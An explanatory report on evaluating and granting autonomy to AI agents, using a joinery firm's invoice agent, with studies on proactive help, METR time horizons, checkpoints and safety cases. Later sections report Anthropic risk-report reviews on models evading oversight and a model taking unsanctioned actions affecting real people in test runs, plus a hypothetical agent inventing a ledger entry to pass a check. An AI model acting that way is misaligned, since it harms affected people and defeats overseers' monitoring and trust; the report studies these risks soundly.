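In *Proactive Agent* (2025), Lu, Yang and colleagues tested whether language models could tell from a person's computer activity when to offer help. A separate model, trained on people's judgements, predicted whether the user would have accepted each offer. The model they trained for the task detected every time the user needed help, but its precision, the share of its offers that were wanted, was about 50%, compared with about 48% for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

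Those models missed almost nothing mainly because they offered help nearly every time. At 50% precision, half the offers are unwanted, so Horvitz's rule favours an average offer only if a wanted one helps at least as much as an unwanted one harms. That may be true of a notice that takes a second to dismiss, but not of a payment. The models are now two years old, and those in current products may time their offers much better. The test is still a useful template for a firm's own tests, because it includes cases where the right response is to do nothing.

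An agent that starts work unasked also has to find the right task. In *Beyond Reactivity*, Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) gave models a collection of a user's documents that contained an unstated problem. The models had to search for the problem, identify it and choose an action to resolve it. The best two, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, completed all three steps in 40% of cases. An agent can therefore be polite about interrupting and still miss a problem that needs attention.

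Timing affects whether people accept help. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day study of 15 professional developers, who received 229 unprompted suggestions about the quality of their code. The developers engaged with 52% of suggestions that arrived at a natural break, such as just after saving a finished change. They dismissed 62% of those that arrived in the middle of a task, such as after declining an edit. They took about 45 seconds to interpret a well-timed suggestion, compared with 101 seconds for help they had requested.

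Forty-five seconds is close to the one minute assumed above for reading a request, but it leaves out the time a person needs to get back to interrupted work, which may be longer. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Pu, Lazaro and colleagues compared a proactive coding assistant with one that waited for prompts. The 18 participants worked more efficiently with the proactive assistant, but it disrupted their work. A version that showed what the assistant was doing, and where, reduced the disruption.

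Both experiments were small and studied suggestions made to programmers who were at their screens. Engaging with a suggestion is also different from endorsing a completed action. A developer can open a suggestion out of curiosity and reject it without consequence, while the owner of the joinery firm may find out about an unwanted bill only when the customer rings to complain.

### Dots and Muse

OpenAI explains that a dot's user sets its goal, chooses which apps it may reach and decides which actions it may take alone. The dot works on its own cloud computer and brings results back for review. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, it also begins with context from ChatGPT's memory, so it may have something to act on before the user sets it a task. Ortiz, a journalist who had been sceptical of proactive agents, set up a dot and, without entering anything else, began to get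 notifications that "honestly amazed" her. Her experience shows how little a user has to request, but one person's good experience is no substitute for an acceptance rate.

Since October, OpenAI has let some users exchange text messages with their dots, which also text them unprompted with updates that may be relevant. OpenAI says a dot might also, unasked, notice an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or spot a clash in an event's volunteer rota and help rearrange the shifts. Looking for a deal does no harm if the user is happy with the present one. But rearranging shifts affects people who never agreed to deal with an agent, and a volunteer who has already changed her plans can't easily change them back.

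Dots need the user's approval to make purchases. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules that users can write and a separate check that reviews what a dot is about to do. A new activity view shows background work and lets the user stop or redirect it.

Muse, the agent Meta (2026) launched in September, makes suggestions unprompted. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, or propose a dinner party menu that accounts for the guests' diets. Once a user shares a larger goal, Muse makes a plan and advances the work by itself. It can fill in forms and negotiate for the user, but it checks with them before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase.

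A second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything Meta's Muse agent sends to the internet. Sentinel allows low-risk tasks and stops to ask before consequential ones, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. Meta shows users what Muse has done and what it plans to do. Seeing the plans is especially useful when an agent starts work unasked, because the user can cancel a task before it begins.

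Meta has also reduced the loss from a mistaken purchase. Link, the payment service Muse uses, offers free returns and a return guarantee on eligible purchases. Where a shop doesn't accept Link directly, Stripe, which runs Link, issues a single-use card limited to the purchase the user approved. These measures lower Horvitz's *C*, so Muse could justify buying with less certainty that the user wants the item than an agent with an ordinary credit card would need. Meta still requires the user's approval. No comparable measures reduce the loss from a mistaken email.

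TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that users can adjust how proactive Muse is. Changing this setting resembles moving the threshold for acting unasked, though the right threshold is far lower for suggesting a menu than for renegotiating a bill.

Companies also have to decide what happens when the agent asks for permission and nobody is there to answer. In Grok Bot, a request from a chat the user is in waits for an answer. A request from work that started without the user expires after about 10 minutes and the action doesn't run, which is the safer default for a bookkeeper who is asleep. But the expired request may include an option to always allow the action. Someone who finds five expired requests in the morning has an obvious reason to clear the backlog by clicking that option, which would give the agent standing permission.

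### Notify, propose, act

A firm can expand an agent's freedom to start work unasked in four steps, ordered by how much harm an unwanted task can do. The evidence for each step has to come from the step before it.

| Step | What the invoice agent may do unasked | What the firm should know first |
|---|---|---|
| Notify | Tell the bookkeeper that the kitchen has no bill | How many useful and useless notices the agent would have sent on last year's records |
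| Propose | Draft the bill and ask whether to send it | What share of notices she endorses, and whether she still reads them after several weeks |
| Do what can be undone | Enter a provisional bill in the ledger | What share of proposals she endorses, what the rest would have cost, and whether the undo works |
| Do what cannot be undone | Send the bill, or pay a supplier | What share of completed actions she endorses, and how bad the worst mistake could be |

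OpenAI had a product close to the first step a year before dots. ChatGPT Pulse, launched in September 2025, showed users material they hadn't requested. In Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), Fidji Simo of OpenAI said the aim was to help users even when they didn't think to ask. Both dots and Muse are at the second step for purchases but at the third for background research, because users can ignore the results of that research.

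AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026), a post by a design consultancy, proposes a different division. Agents would take any reversible action without a prompt, and the high-stakes ones would go into a digest for the user to review later. Irreversible, low-stakes actions would follow a fixed rule, and only irreversible, high-stakes actions would need live approval. The consultancy offers no trial of the approach. This approach would spare the bookkeeper many pointless prompts, but a digest protects her only if she reads it while she can still reverse the action. A bank might recall a payment within an hour but refuse the next morning, so the firm should classify an action by whether someone can still undo it when they're likely to notice it.

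To measure endorsement, the owner could take a random sample of the tasks the agent started and ask the bookkeeper whether she would have requested each one. Counting complaints would overstate endorsement, because she may never have noticed some of the tasks. Her answers may also be generous, since it's easy to approve of work that is already finished. The owner should therefore include some tasks that look ready to start but shouldn't be, such as billing for a completed job when the bill is deliberately on hold, and check whether the agent leaves them alone.

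Suppose the agent starts 200 tasks unasked and its user endorses 180 of them. If each endorsed task saves 5 minutes and each of the others wastes 60 minutes, the agent saves 900 minutes and wastes 1,200. The firm loses 300 minutes overall, despite a 90% endorsement rate. With 188 endorsed tasks, it would have gained 220 minutes.

The average can also mislead. The 1,200 wasted minutes might come from 20 mistakes that each took an hour to fix, or from 19 that took 5 minutes each and one that took more than 18 hours. The endorsement rate is 90% in both cases. In the second case, the firm should find out what kind of task went so badly, keep that kind at the proposal step, and let the agent start the others.

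An agent's good record on reversible tasks isn't enough to decide whether it may start irreversible ones. If the bookkeeper endorses 97% of the agent's provisional ledger entries, the agent is comfortably above the 92% threshold for that work. But at the same rate, three in every hundred payments it started would be unwanted, and the threshold for payments allows only about one in 1,100.

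## What changes when an agent works for hours or days?

The joinery firm's records so far cover jobs that take the agent a few minutes. The year-end accounts would take it two days, and an agent that does short jobs well may not do long ones well. The best-known measure of how well models handle longer work is the time horizon, which measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled human.

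### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and for most tasks it uses the average of their successful times as the task's length. It then has an agent try each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length.

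That horizon was about an hour for the best model in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon had reached 27 hours by November 2026 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

The 27 hours are the time a person would need. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete, so the agent might finish in an afternoon. The firm therefore can't compare a two-day run directly with the horizon. If the agent works five times as fast as the bookkeeper, 48 hours of its work equal 240 hours of hers, almost nine times the horizon.

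However, the accounts may be many short tasks rather than a single long one. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Matching a bank transaction to a ledger entry takes a minute or two, and most matches don't depend on each other. The accounts resemble a long task only where one decision affects later entries, such as how to categorise the timber merchant's delivery charges.

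Long horizons are also hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The task suite had few very long tasks, and METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time would barely change. An error of that size would turn a 27-hour horizon into one of 12 or 62 hours.

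### From half the time to nearly always

If an agent succeeds half the time, the firm has to check every finished job to find the failures. The firm would want a much higher success rate before leaving the agent alone, which means assigning it shorter jobs.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how much shorter. In his model, an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of human task time, however far it has got. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

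2^(−*t*/*h*)

A task of length *h* succeeds half the time, and a task twice as long succeeds a quarter of the time, because the agent has to get through both halves. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence and that failing any one of them fails the whole. Rearranging the formula gives the longest task an agent can do at a success rate *p*:

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/*p*)

An agent with a horizon of 27 hours can handle tasks of up to about 8.7 hours (27 × 0.322) at an 80% success rate, but only up to about 24 minutes (27 × 0.0145 hours) at 99%.

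METR's 80% horizons are shorter than this model predicts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, but METR's estimate was 15. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, when the model predicts 44. METR reads both horizons from the same fitted curve, so comparing them is a weaker test of the model than checking it against raw success rates would be.

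In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate because a new analysis of METR's data had convinced him that the rate falls as a task continues. His revised formula is 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *k* is about 0.6 for most agents and a *k* of 1 gives the original model. The table shows the results of both models and METR's own type of curve for a 27-hour horizon. The steepness of METR's curve comes from GPT-5.

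| Curve | Longest task at 80% success | Longest task at 99% success | Success on a 54-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 24 minutes | 25% |
| Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 35% |
| METR's type of curve | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes | 36% |

The curves agree at 27 hours by design, but their 99% figures differ by a factor of 17. Ord calls such figures "deeply uncertain", and METR doesn't publish them because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that METR's tasks get hardly any harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Cutting a job from 24 minutes to 5 might therefore barely improve reliability, whichever curve is right.

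The curves also can't show whether an agent becomes more or less reliable during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling failure rate. For example, consider an agent with a horizon of 100 hours on easy tasks and 10 hours on hard ones, and a constant failure rate on each. Given equal numbers of both, it completes 72% of ten-hour tasks and 56% of twenty-hour tasks. If the failure rate were constant across all tasks, a 72% success rate at ten hours would imply 51% at twenty. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable as it works, although its failure rate doesn't change on either kind of task.

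In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate may therefore mean that an agent can do half of a firm's jobs and will keep failing at the other half.

Zhao used repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two explanations. Under assumptions that METR's data cannot verify, the results for five leading models ruled out a constant or falling failure rate. In a newer version of the data, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. This matters to the joinery firm because a falling rate would justify watching the agent less closely on the second day, and a rising rate more closely.

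### From benchmarks to a firm's own work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on knowledge nobody has written down. At OpenAI, agents working on real research needed no human intervention to complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also estimates success rates by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

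With a 27-hour horizon, Ord's original formula predicts about 93% success on a three-hour task, twice the 46% that OpenAI observed. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher may step in on a task the agent could have finished alone, but the gap is large enough that a firm shouldn't plan its runs around a benchmark horizon. The formula also implies that doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Squaring 46% gives 21%, well below the 35% that OpenAI reported for the longer tasks. Agents may hold up better on long work than a constant failure rate implies, or researchers may choose more carefully which long jobs to hand over.

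Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from the same OpenAI data that benchmarks greatly overstate how long agents can work alone. His ratios imply that OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of only about 12 minutes on in-house work in September. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Agents can still do long jobs under direction. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks of a few days. However, more than half of OpenAI's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

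Failing a task is also different from doing harm. If the invoice agent gets stuck on a foreign-currency payment, stops and reports the problem, it has failed, but the firm has lost only some time. If it balances the accounts by inventing an entry for a missing £340, it may pass an automatic check but leave the firm with false books. The horizon counts the first case as a failure but could miss the second, so the firm has to measure harm separately.

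Most agent actions can do little permanent damage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer service were irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. At that average rate, a run of 1,000 actions would include about eight irreversible ones. A bookkeeper without time to check all 1,000 could still check those eight.

### How long agents run in practice

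Most uninterrupted stretches of work are short. In early 2026, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened slightly.

Anthropic concluded that there was a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. The longest turns had lengthened steadily rather than jumping with each new model, which suggested that people were gradually using abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

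Anthropic also contrasted its longest turns, then about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It warned that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures how long Claude runs and the second how long a person would need. This difference could account for the whole gap. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers about five hours of human work.

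The short median turn length is equally hard to interpret. Someone who asks Claude to rename a file gets a turn of a few seconds, however much autonomy they would have allowed it. Even a real overhang, where agents can handle longer work than users give them, would only show that they could succeed at that work about half the time, which doesn't justify leaving them unsupervised.

Newer figures measure how much Claude does per request rather than how long it takes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each prompt led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100, and Claude wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn. Prompts from people who knew the subject well led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices. The analysis excludes sessions that run without a person present,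 which Anthropic says are a substantial share of use, so it probably misses the longest unattended runs.

### Coming back to a finished run

The crews in the nuclear simulator were at their controls when a valve stuck, and a driver taking over from a Level 3 car is at least in the driver's seat. The bookkeeper, however, returns after two days of other work. She has more time than the driver, but she doesn't know what the agent has been doing and must work it out from its records.

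Those records can be too long to read. Anthropic's averages work out at 240 words per action, so a run of 1,000 actions would produce 240,000 words, which would take nearly 17 hours to read at 240 words a minute. She will probably rely on the agent's summary instead, much as the participant who ordered pizza through Magentic-UI relied on its inaccurate log.

Early errors may also have spread by then. Suppose the accounts contain 2,400 entries and the agent completes 50 an hour, finishing in two days. If it puts the timber merchant in the wrong category at the start, and one entry in eight involves that merchant, there will be 25 wrong entries after four hours and 300 after two days. At 2.4 minutes each, correcting 25 entries would take her an hour, and correcting 300 would take 12 hours.

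The bookkeeper can find such an error more easily by reviewing the agent's decisions than by reviewing entries. The 2,400 entries might rest on 80 decisions about how to treat a supplier or a type of charge. The agent could list these decisions, starting with those that affect the most entries, and mark the ones it was unsure about. The bookkeeper would see the timber merchant's category near the top. She would still have to sample individual entries, because the agent may not have followed its own decisions or may have left some off the list.

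### Where to put the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a planned point at which the agent has to stop for review. How often to schedule one depends on what a check costs and how fast an error grows. Let *c* be the minutes a check takes, *r* the number of spreading errors the agent makes per hour, and *g* the minutes of correction that each error adds for every hour nobody notices it. If the bookkeeper checks every *T* hours and catches everything, an error lasts *T*/2 hours on average. The cost per hour of the run is then:

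*c*/*T* + *rgT*/2

The first term falls as checks become rarer and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rg*))

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, the agent makes one spreading error every 20 hours, and each error adds 15 minutes of correction for every hour it goes unnoticed, as the timber merchant's category does. The best interval between checks is then about five hours. Checks and corrections would take the bookkeeper about three hours over the whole run, compared with more than 14 if she checked only at the end.

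If she catches only half the errors at each check, the rest continue to the next one, and the best interval between checks falls to about three hours. This assumes she checks just as carefully when she checks more often, and the research on approvals gives some reason to doubt that.

The firm could trigger a checkpoint based on cost or whether an action can be undone, as well as on time.

| Trigger | Example at the joinery firm | Error it limits | Error that gets past it |
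|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Every five hours of work | A wrong category that spreads | A wrong payment sent between checks |
| Cost | When payments since the last check would exceed £500 | A series of small wrong payments | A wrong category, which costs nothing until the firm files its tax return |
| Irreversibility | Before a payment, an email to a customer or a tax filing | The wrong action itself, if the bookkeeper recognises it | An error hidden in the entries behind the action |

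A cost limit should apply to the total since the last check. If it applied to each payment separately, the agent could make ten payments of £490 without stopping.

Checking before irreversible actions gives the best protection for the fewest interruptions, but it can come too late to be useful. When the agent asks to file the tax return, which depends on 2,400 entries, the bookkeeper can judge the request only if she has already reviewed the decisions behind them. The firm therefore needs scheduled checks while the agent prepares the accounts, as well as a check before filing. Since one check in a two-day run will probably fall overnight, the agent could continue with entries that don't depend on an open question and hold the others until she arrives.

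An agent can also create its own checkpoints by stopping to ask questions. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but an agent that is confident about the timber merchant's category is unlikely to ask about it. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments.

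### What to test before lengthening a run

The joinery firm can test longer runs on last year's accounts, since it already has the correct version. It could have the agent do one month, then a quarter, then the full year, several times each, on a copy with no connection to the bank. Zhao argues that only experiments on the same task at several lengths can settle whether failure rates rise within a task. If the agent makes more errors per 100 entries in the full-year runs, and the later months are no harder than the earlier ones, the length of the run is probably the cause. If it fails on the same suppliers every time, the bookkeeper can handle those suppliers and let the agent run longer on the rest.

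The owner should count harmful actions, including attempted payments that the test copy blocked, separately from unfinished work. He should also check whether the agent still follows a limit from its first instructions near the end of the run, because the harness may have replaced those instructions with a summary by then.

The owner could also test the bookkeeper by planting a wrong category in the first hour and letting the agent finish without her. When she opens the file two days later, he would record whether she finds the error, how long it takes her, and how many entries it has affected. If she finds it after a one-month run but misses it after a full-year run, the firm should keep the shorter runs or add checkpoints, even if the agent's error rate is the same at both lengths.

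Finally, the firm should stop a run halfway, correct one category and resume it. The agent should apply the correction to the entries it has already made and to new ones, and leave the rest of its work intact. If it can't, a bookkeeper who finds a mistake at the first checkpoint may have to start the whole job again or correct every affected entry herself.

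## How much evidence is enough for a step up?

Suppose the joinery firm's agent has done well in the trials of its memory, unprompted work and longer runs, and the owner now wants to let it make small payments to suppliers on file without asking permission. Whether the trials justify this depends on exactly what he is claiming about the agent, and "the agent is reliable" is too vague to test.

### What a justification should state

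A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a single step up, it can fit on one page.

| Part | The joinery firm's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than one unprompted payment in 750 will be wrong |
| Baseline | The present arrangement, in which the bookkeeper approves every payment |
| Conditions covered | Invoices up to £500 from suppliers on file, paid to the account on file, with the current model |
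| Result that reverses the step | Two wrong payments in a year, or one payment to an account that isn't on file |

The figure of 750 comes from the firm's costs. Checking a payment takes two minutes, or about 67p of the bookkeeper's time, and a wrong payment could lose the firm £500. If her check catches every error, dropping it saves money only when fewer than one payment in 750 is wrong.

The owner should decide what result would reverse the step before granting it, while there is no mistake he might want to explain away. If the agent makes 400 payments a year and gets one in 750 wrong, it has a 41% chance of at least one error in a year, so reversing the step at the first error would often penalise an acceptable agent. Its chance of two or more errors is only 10%, whereas an agent that gets one in 50 wrong would almost certainly make at least two. A payment to an unknown account is different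 because a rule in the harness should make it impossible, so even one shows that the rule has failed.

AI companies seldom make claims this definite. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they don't produce structured, standardised safety claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Even a definite threshold can be hard to apply. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic used "a doubling of the pace of progress beyond pre-AI-acceleration rates" as a threshold for AI-accelerated research and said its models had not met it. METR drew on extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

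### Three grounds for calling a step safe

*Safety Cases* (2024) sorts the arguments that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe by what they rely on. Three of them also suit smaller harms and smaller firms:

- **Inability:** the agent cannot do serious harm in any realistic setting. For example, it may be too unskilled to get past the bank's security checks.
- **Control:** the agent might be able to do harm, but safeguards would stop it. The bank could refuse any payment above £500, whatever the agent requests.
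- **Trustworthiness:** the agent could do harm and nothing would reliably stop it, but it behaves well anyway.

Another argument, deference, relies on assessments by credible AI advisers that the system is safe. The firm would then need reasons to trust those advisers.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rest on inability, meaning that the model is incapable of harm, because the methods for showing this are relatively well established. But that argument stops holding as models improve. Developers will then have to depend on showing control and trustworthiness, for which the methods are less developed, at a time when the models are more dangerous. The joinery firm has the same problem on a small scale. It is considering a step up because its agent has become better at the job, but a more skilled agent is also more likely to be capable of harm.

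### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses all three grounds. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get round the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. Much of the later argument depends on this claim, because if models can't hide misbehaviour, a search that finds no severe misbehaviour is evidence that there is little to find. The report also argues from control that a model trying to do harm would probably need several attempts, and that Anthropic's monitoring would probably catch one of them, allowing staff to step in. Finally, it uses alignment tests, which look for harmful aims or behaviour, to argue that the models are unlikely to have severe hidden problems.

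Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models "very low" in February, then raised the rating to "low" because of its models' recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

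METR agreed with Anthropic's rating but relied most on the reason that will stop holding first. Its review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. But Anthropic redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions before publication.

Showing that a model lacks a capability is also becoming harder. In its review of Anthropic's February report, METR noted that Claude models scored too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for those tests to measure their limits. Anthropic therefore based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper bound on what the model could do. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects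 lasting several weeks, but it needed evidence beyond the tests to do so.

### Three divided by the number of trials

If the joinery firm wants to rely on its agent's good behaviour, it needs to know how many correct payments would be enough. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is wrong, and suppose that errors are independent, so that one payment going wrong makes another no more likely to. The probability of *n* correct payments in a row is then:

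(1 − *p*)^*n*

A 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. Any higher error rate would make the record even less likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. After 400 correct payments, the firm can be 95% confident only that fewer than one in 133 is wrong. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong, it would need about 30,000 correct payments, which would take 75 years at 400 a year.

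The firm doesn't need to show an error rate as low as one in 10,000, but even its own claim takes a lot of evidence to support. The owner can reduce the amount of evidence needed by limiting how much a wrong payment could cost.

| Largest unprompted payment | Highest acceptable error rate | Correct payments needed | Time at 400 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,840 | 1 in 2,760 | 8,280 | About 21 years |
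| £500 | 1 in 750 | 2,250 | Between 5 and 6 years |
| £100 | 1 in 150 | 450 | Just over a year |

The table assumes that the agent is equally accurate on large and small invoices and that a wrong payment loses the full amount. On these assumptions, a lower limit reduces the loss the bank must allow for as much as years of good behaviour would, and the bank can enforce it whether or not the agent is trustworthy.

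A single failure raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would need about 3,600 payments at the £500 limit instead of 2,250. Even if a later fix works, the firm shouldn't drop the failure from the count, because the agent made the earlier payments without that fix.

### The case of driverless cars

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same reasoning to estimate how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

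That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths at all. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, since (1.96/0.2)² is 96, where 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. At the human death rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Safer cars would take even longer to measure because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not supply the evidence before the cars went on sale. They recommended developing new ways to demonstrate safety and writing regulations that could change with the technology.

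Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Driverless cars would still have the seat belts and air bags that keep many crashes from being fatal, so the crash rate might be more useful. Based on the RAND graph, he estimated that about a million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year at 10,000 miles each.

The joinery firm could likewise count the wrong amounts its checks caught, which are more common than lost money. This works if both have the same causes. An agent that seldom misreads an amount may still act on a forged letter about a supplier's new bank account, so the firm would need to test for that separately.

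### When a thousand trials count as ten

The 3/*n* rule fails badly when trials resemble each other. If a tester runs one invoice 1,000 times and the agent always gets it right, the result says a great deal about that invoice and little about the next one. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If a tester runs each scenario *m* times, for *n* trials in all, the effective number is roughly:

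*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

ρ measures how alike the results are within a scenario. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different ones, and 1 if every run of a scenario has the same result. The next table applies the formula to 30,000 clean trials (300 scenarios run 100 times each).

| Similarity within a scenario (ρ) | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
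|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | About 2,750 | 1 in 917 |
| 0.67 | About 450 | 1 in 149 |
| 1 | 300 | 1 in 100 |

The third row is realistic for some tests. It fits GPT-5's results on METR's tasks, some consistent and some mixed, if the model succeeded half the time on the mixed ones. Trials without failures can't show which row applies, because there is no pattern of failure to measure. A tester can estimate ρ from an older version that did fail, or assume the worst and count each scenario only once, however many times it was run. Either way, 100 new scenarios provide more evidence than 100 more runs of an old one.

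Trials also count only if the failure could have occurred in them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found no incident of similar severity beyond the four already known. A first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of those transcripts, so dividing four by 481 million would make the rate look too low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). The model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so this rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use, but it shows how much the conditions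 matter. The joinery firm would likewise learn nothing about how its agent handles a change of account from 400 correct payments in a year when no supplier changed banks.

Missed errors also raise the bound, to about 3/(*nd*) if a check detects a share *d* of errors. If the reviewer caught errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, the bound after 400 payments with no detected error would be one in 18. The owner therefore needs to compare past payments with the suppliers' own statements rather than count the bookkeeper's refusals.

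Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, did not include the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The wider search found all four again, which is reassuring but doesn't prove much, because a search that detects only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time.

### What each kind of evidence misses

A firm can collect evidence in several ways besides waiting for payments to accumulate. Red-teaming means paying people to try to make the agent fail. In parallel running, the agent decides what it would do with real invoices, but its decisions have no effect and the bookkeeper pays the invoices as before.

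| Evidence | What it can show the joinery firm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Whether the agent can do this kind of work | The firm's own suppliers, notes and settings |
| Seeded faults | What share of planted errors the bookkeeper or a rule catches | How often the agent makes errors, and errors unlike the planted ones |
| Red-teaming | Which tricks make the agent pay the wrong account | How often anyone will try them, and tricks nobody thought of |
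| Parallel running | How often the agent and the bookkeeper disagree on ordinary invoices | Mistakes they both make, and whatever would follow from a real payment |
| Limited release | What happens when small payments to a few suppliers are real | Rare errors, and anything outside the limits |

Parallel running is the easiest way to get realistic trials. The firm could also give the agent five years of old invoices, about 2,000 in all, and have results within days. For new invoices, the bookkeeper should decide before she sees the agent's answer. Red-teaming is better for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. One successful trick shows that the agent can be fooled, but 50 failed attempts may only mean that the red team wasn't very good.

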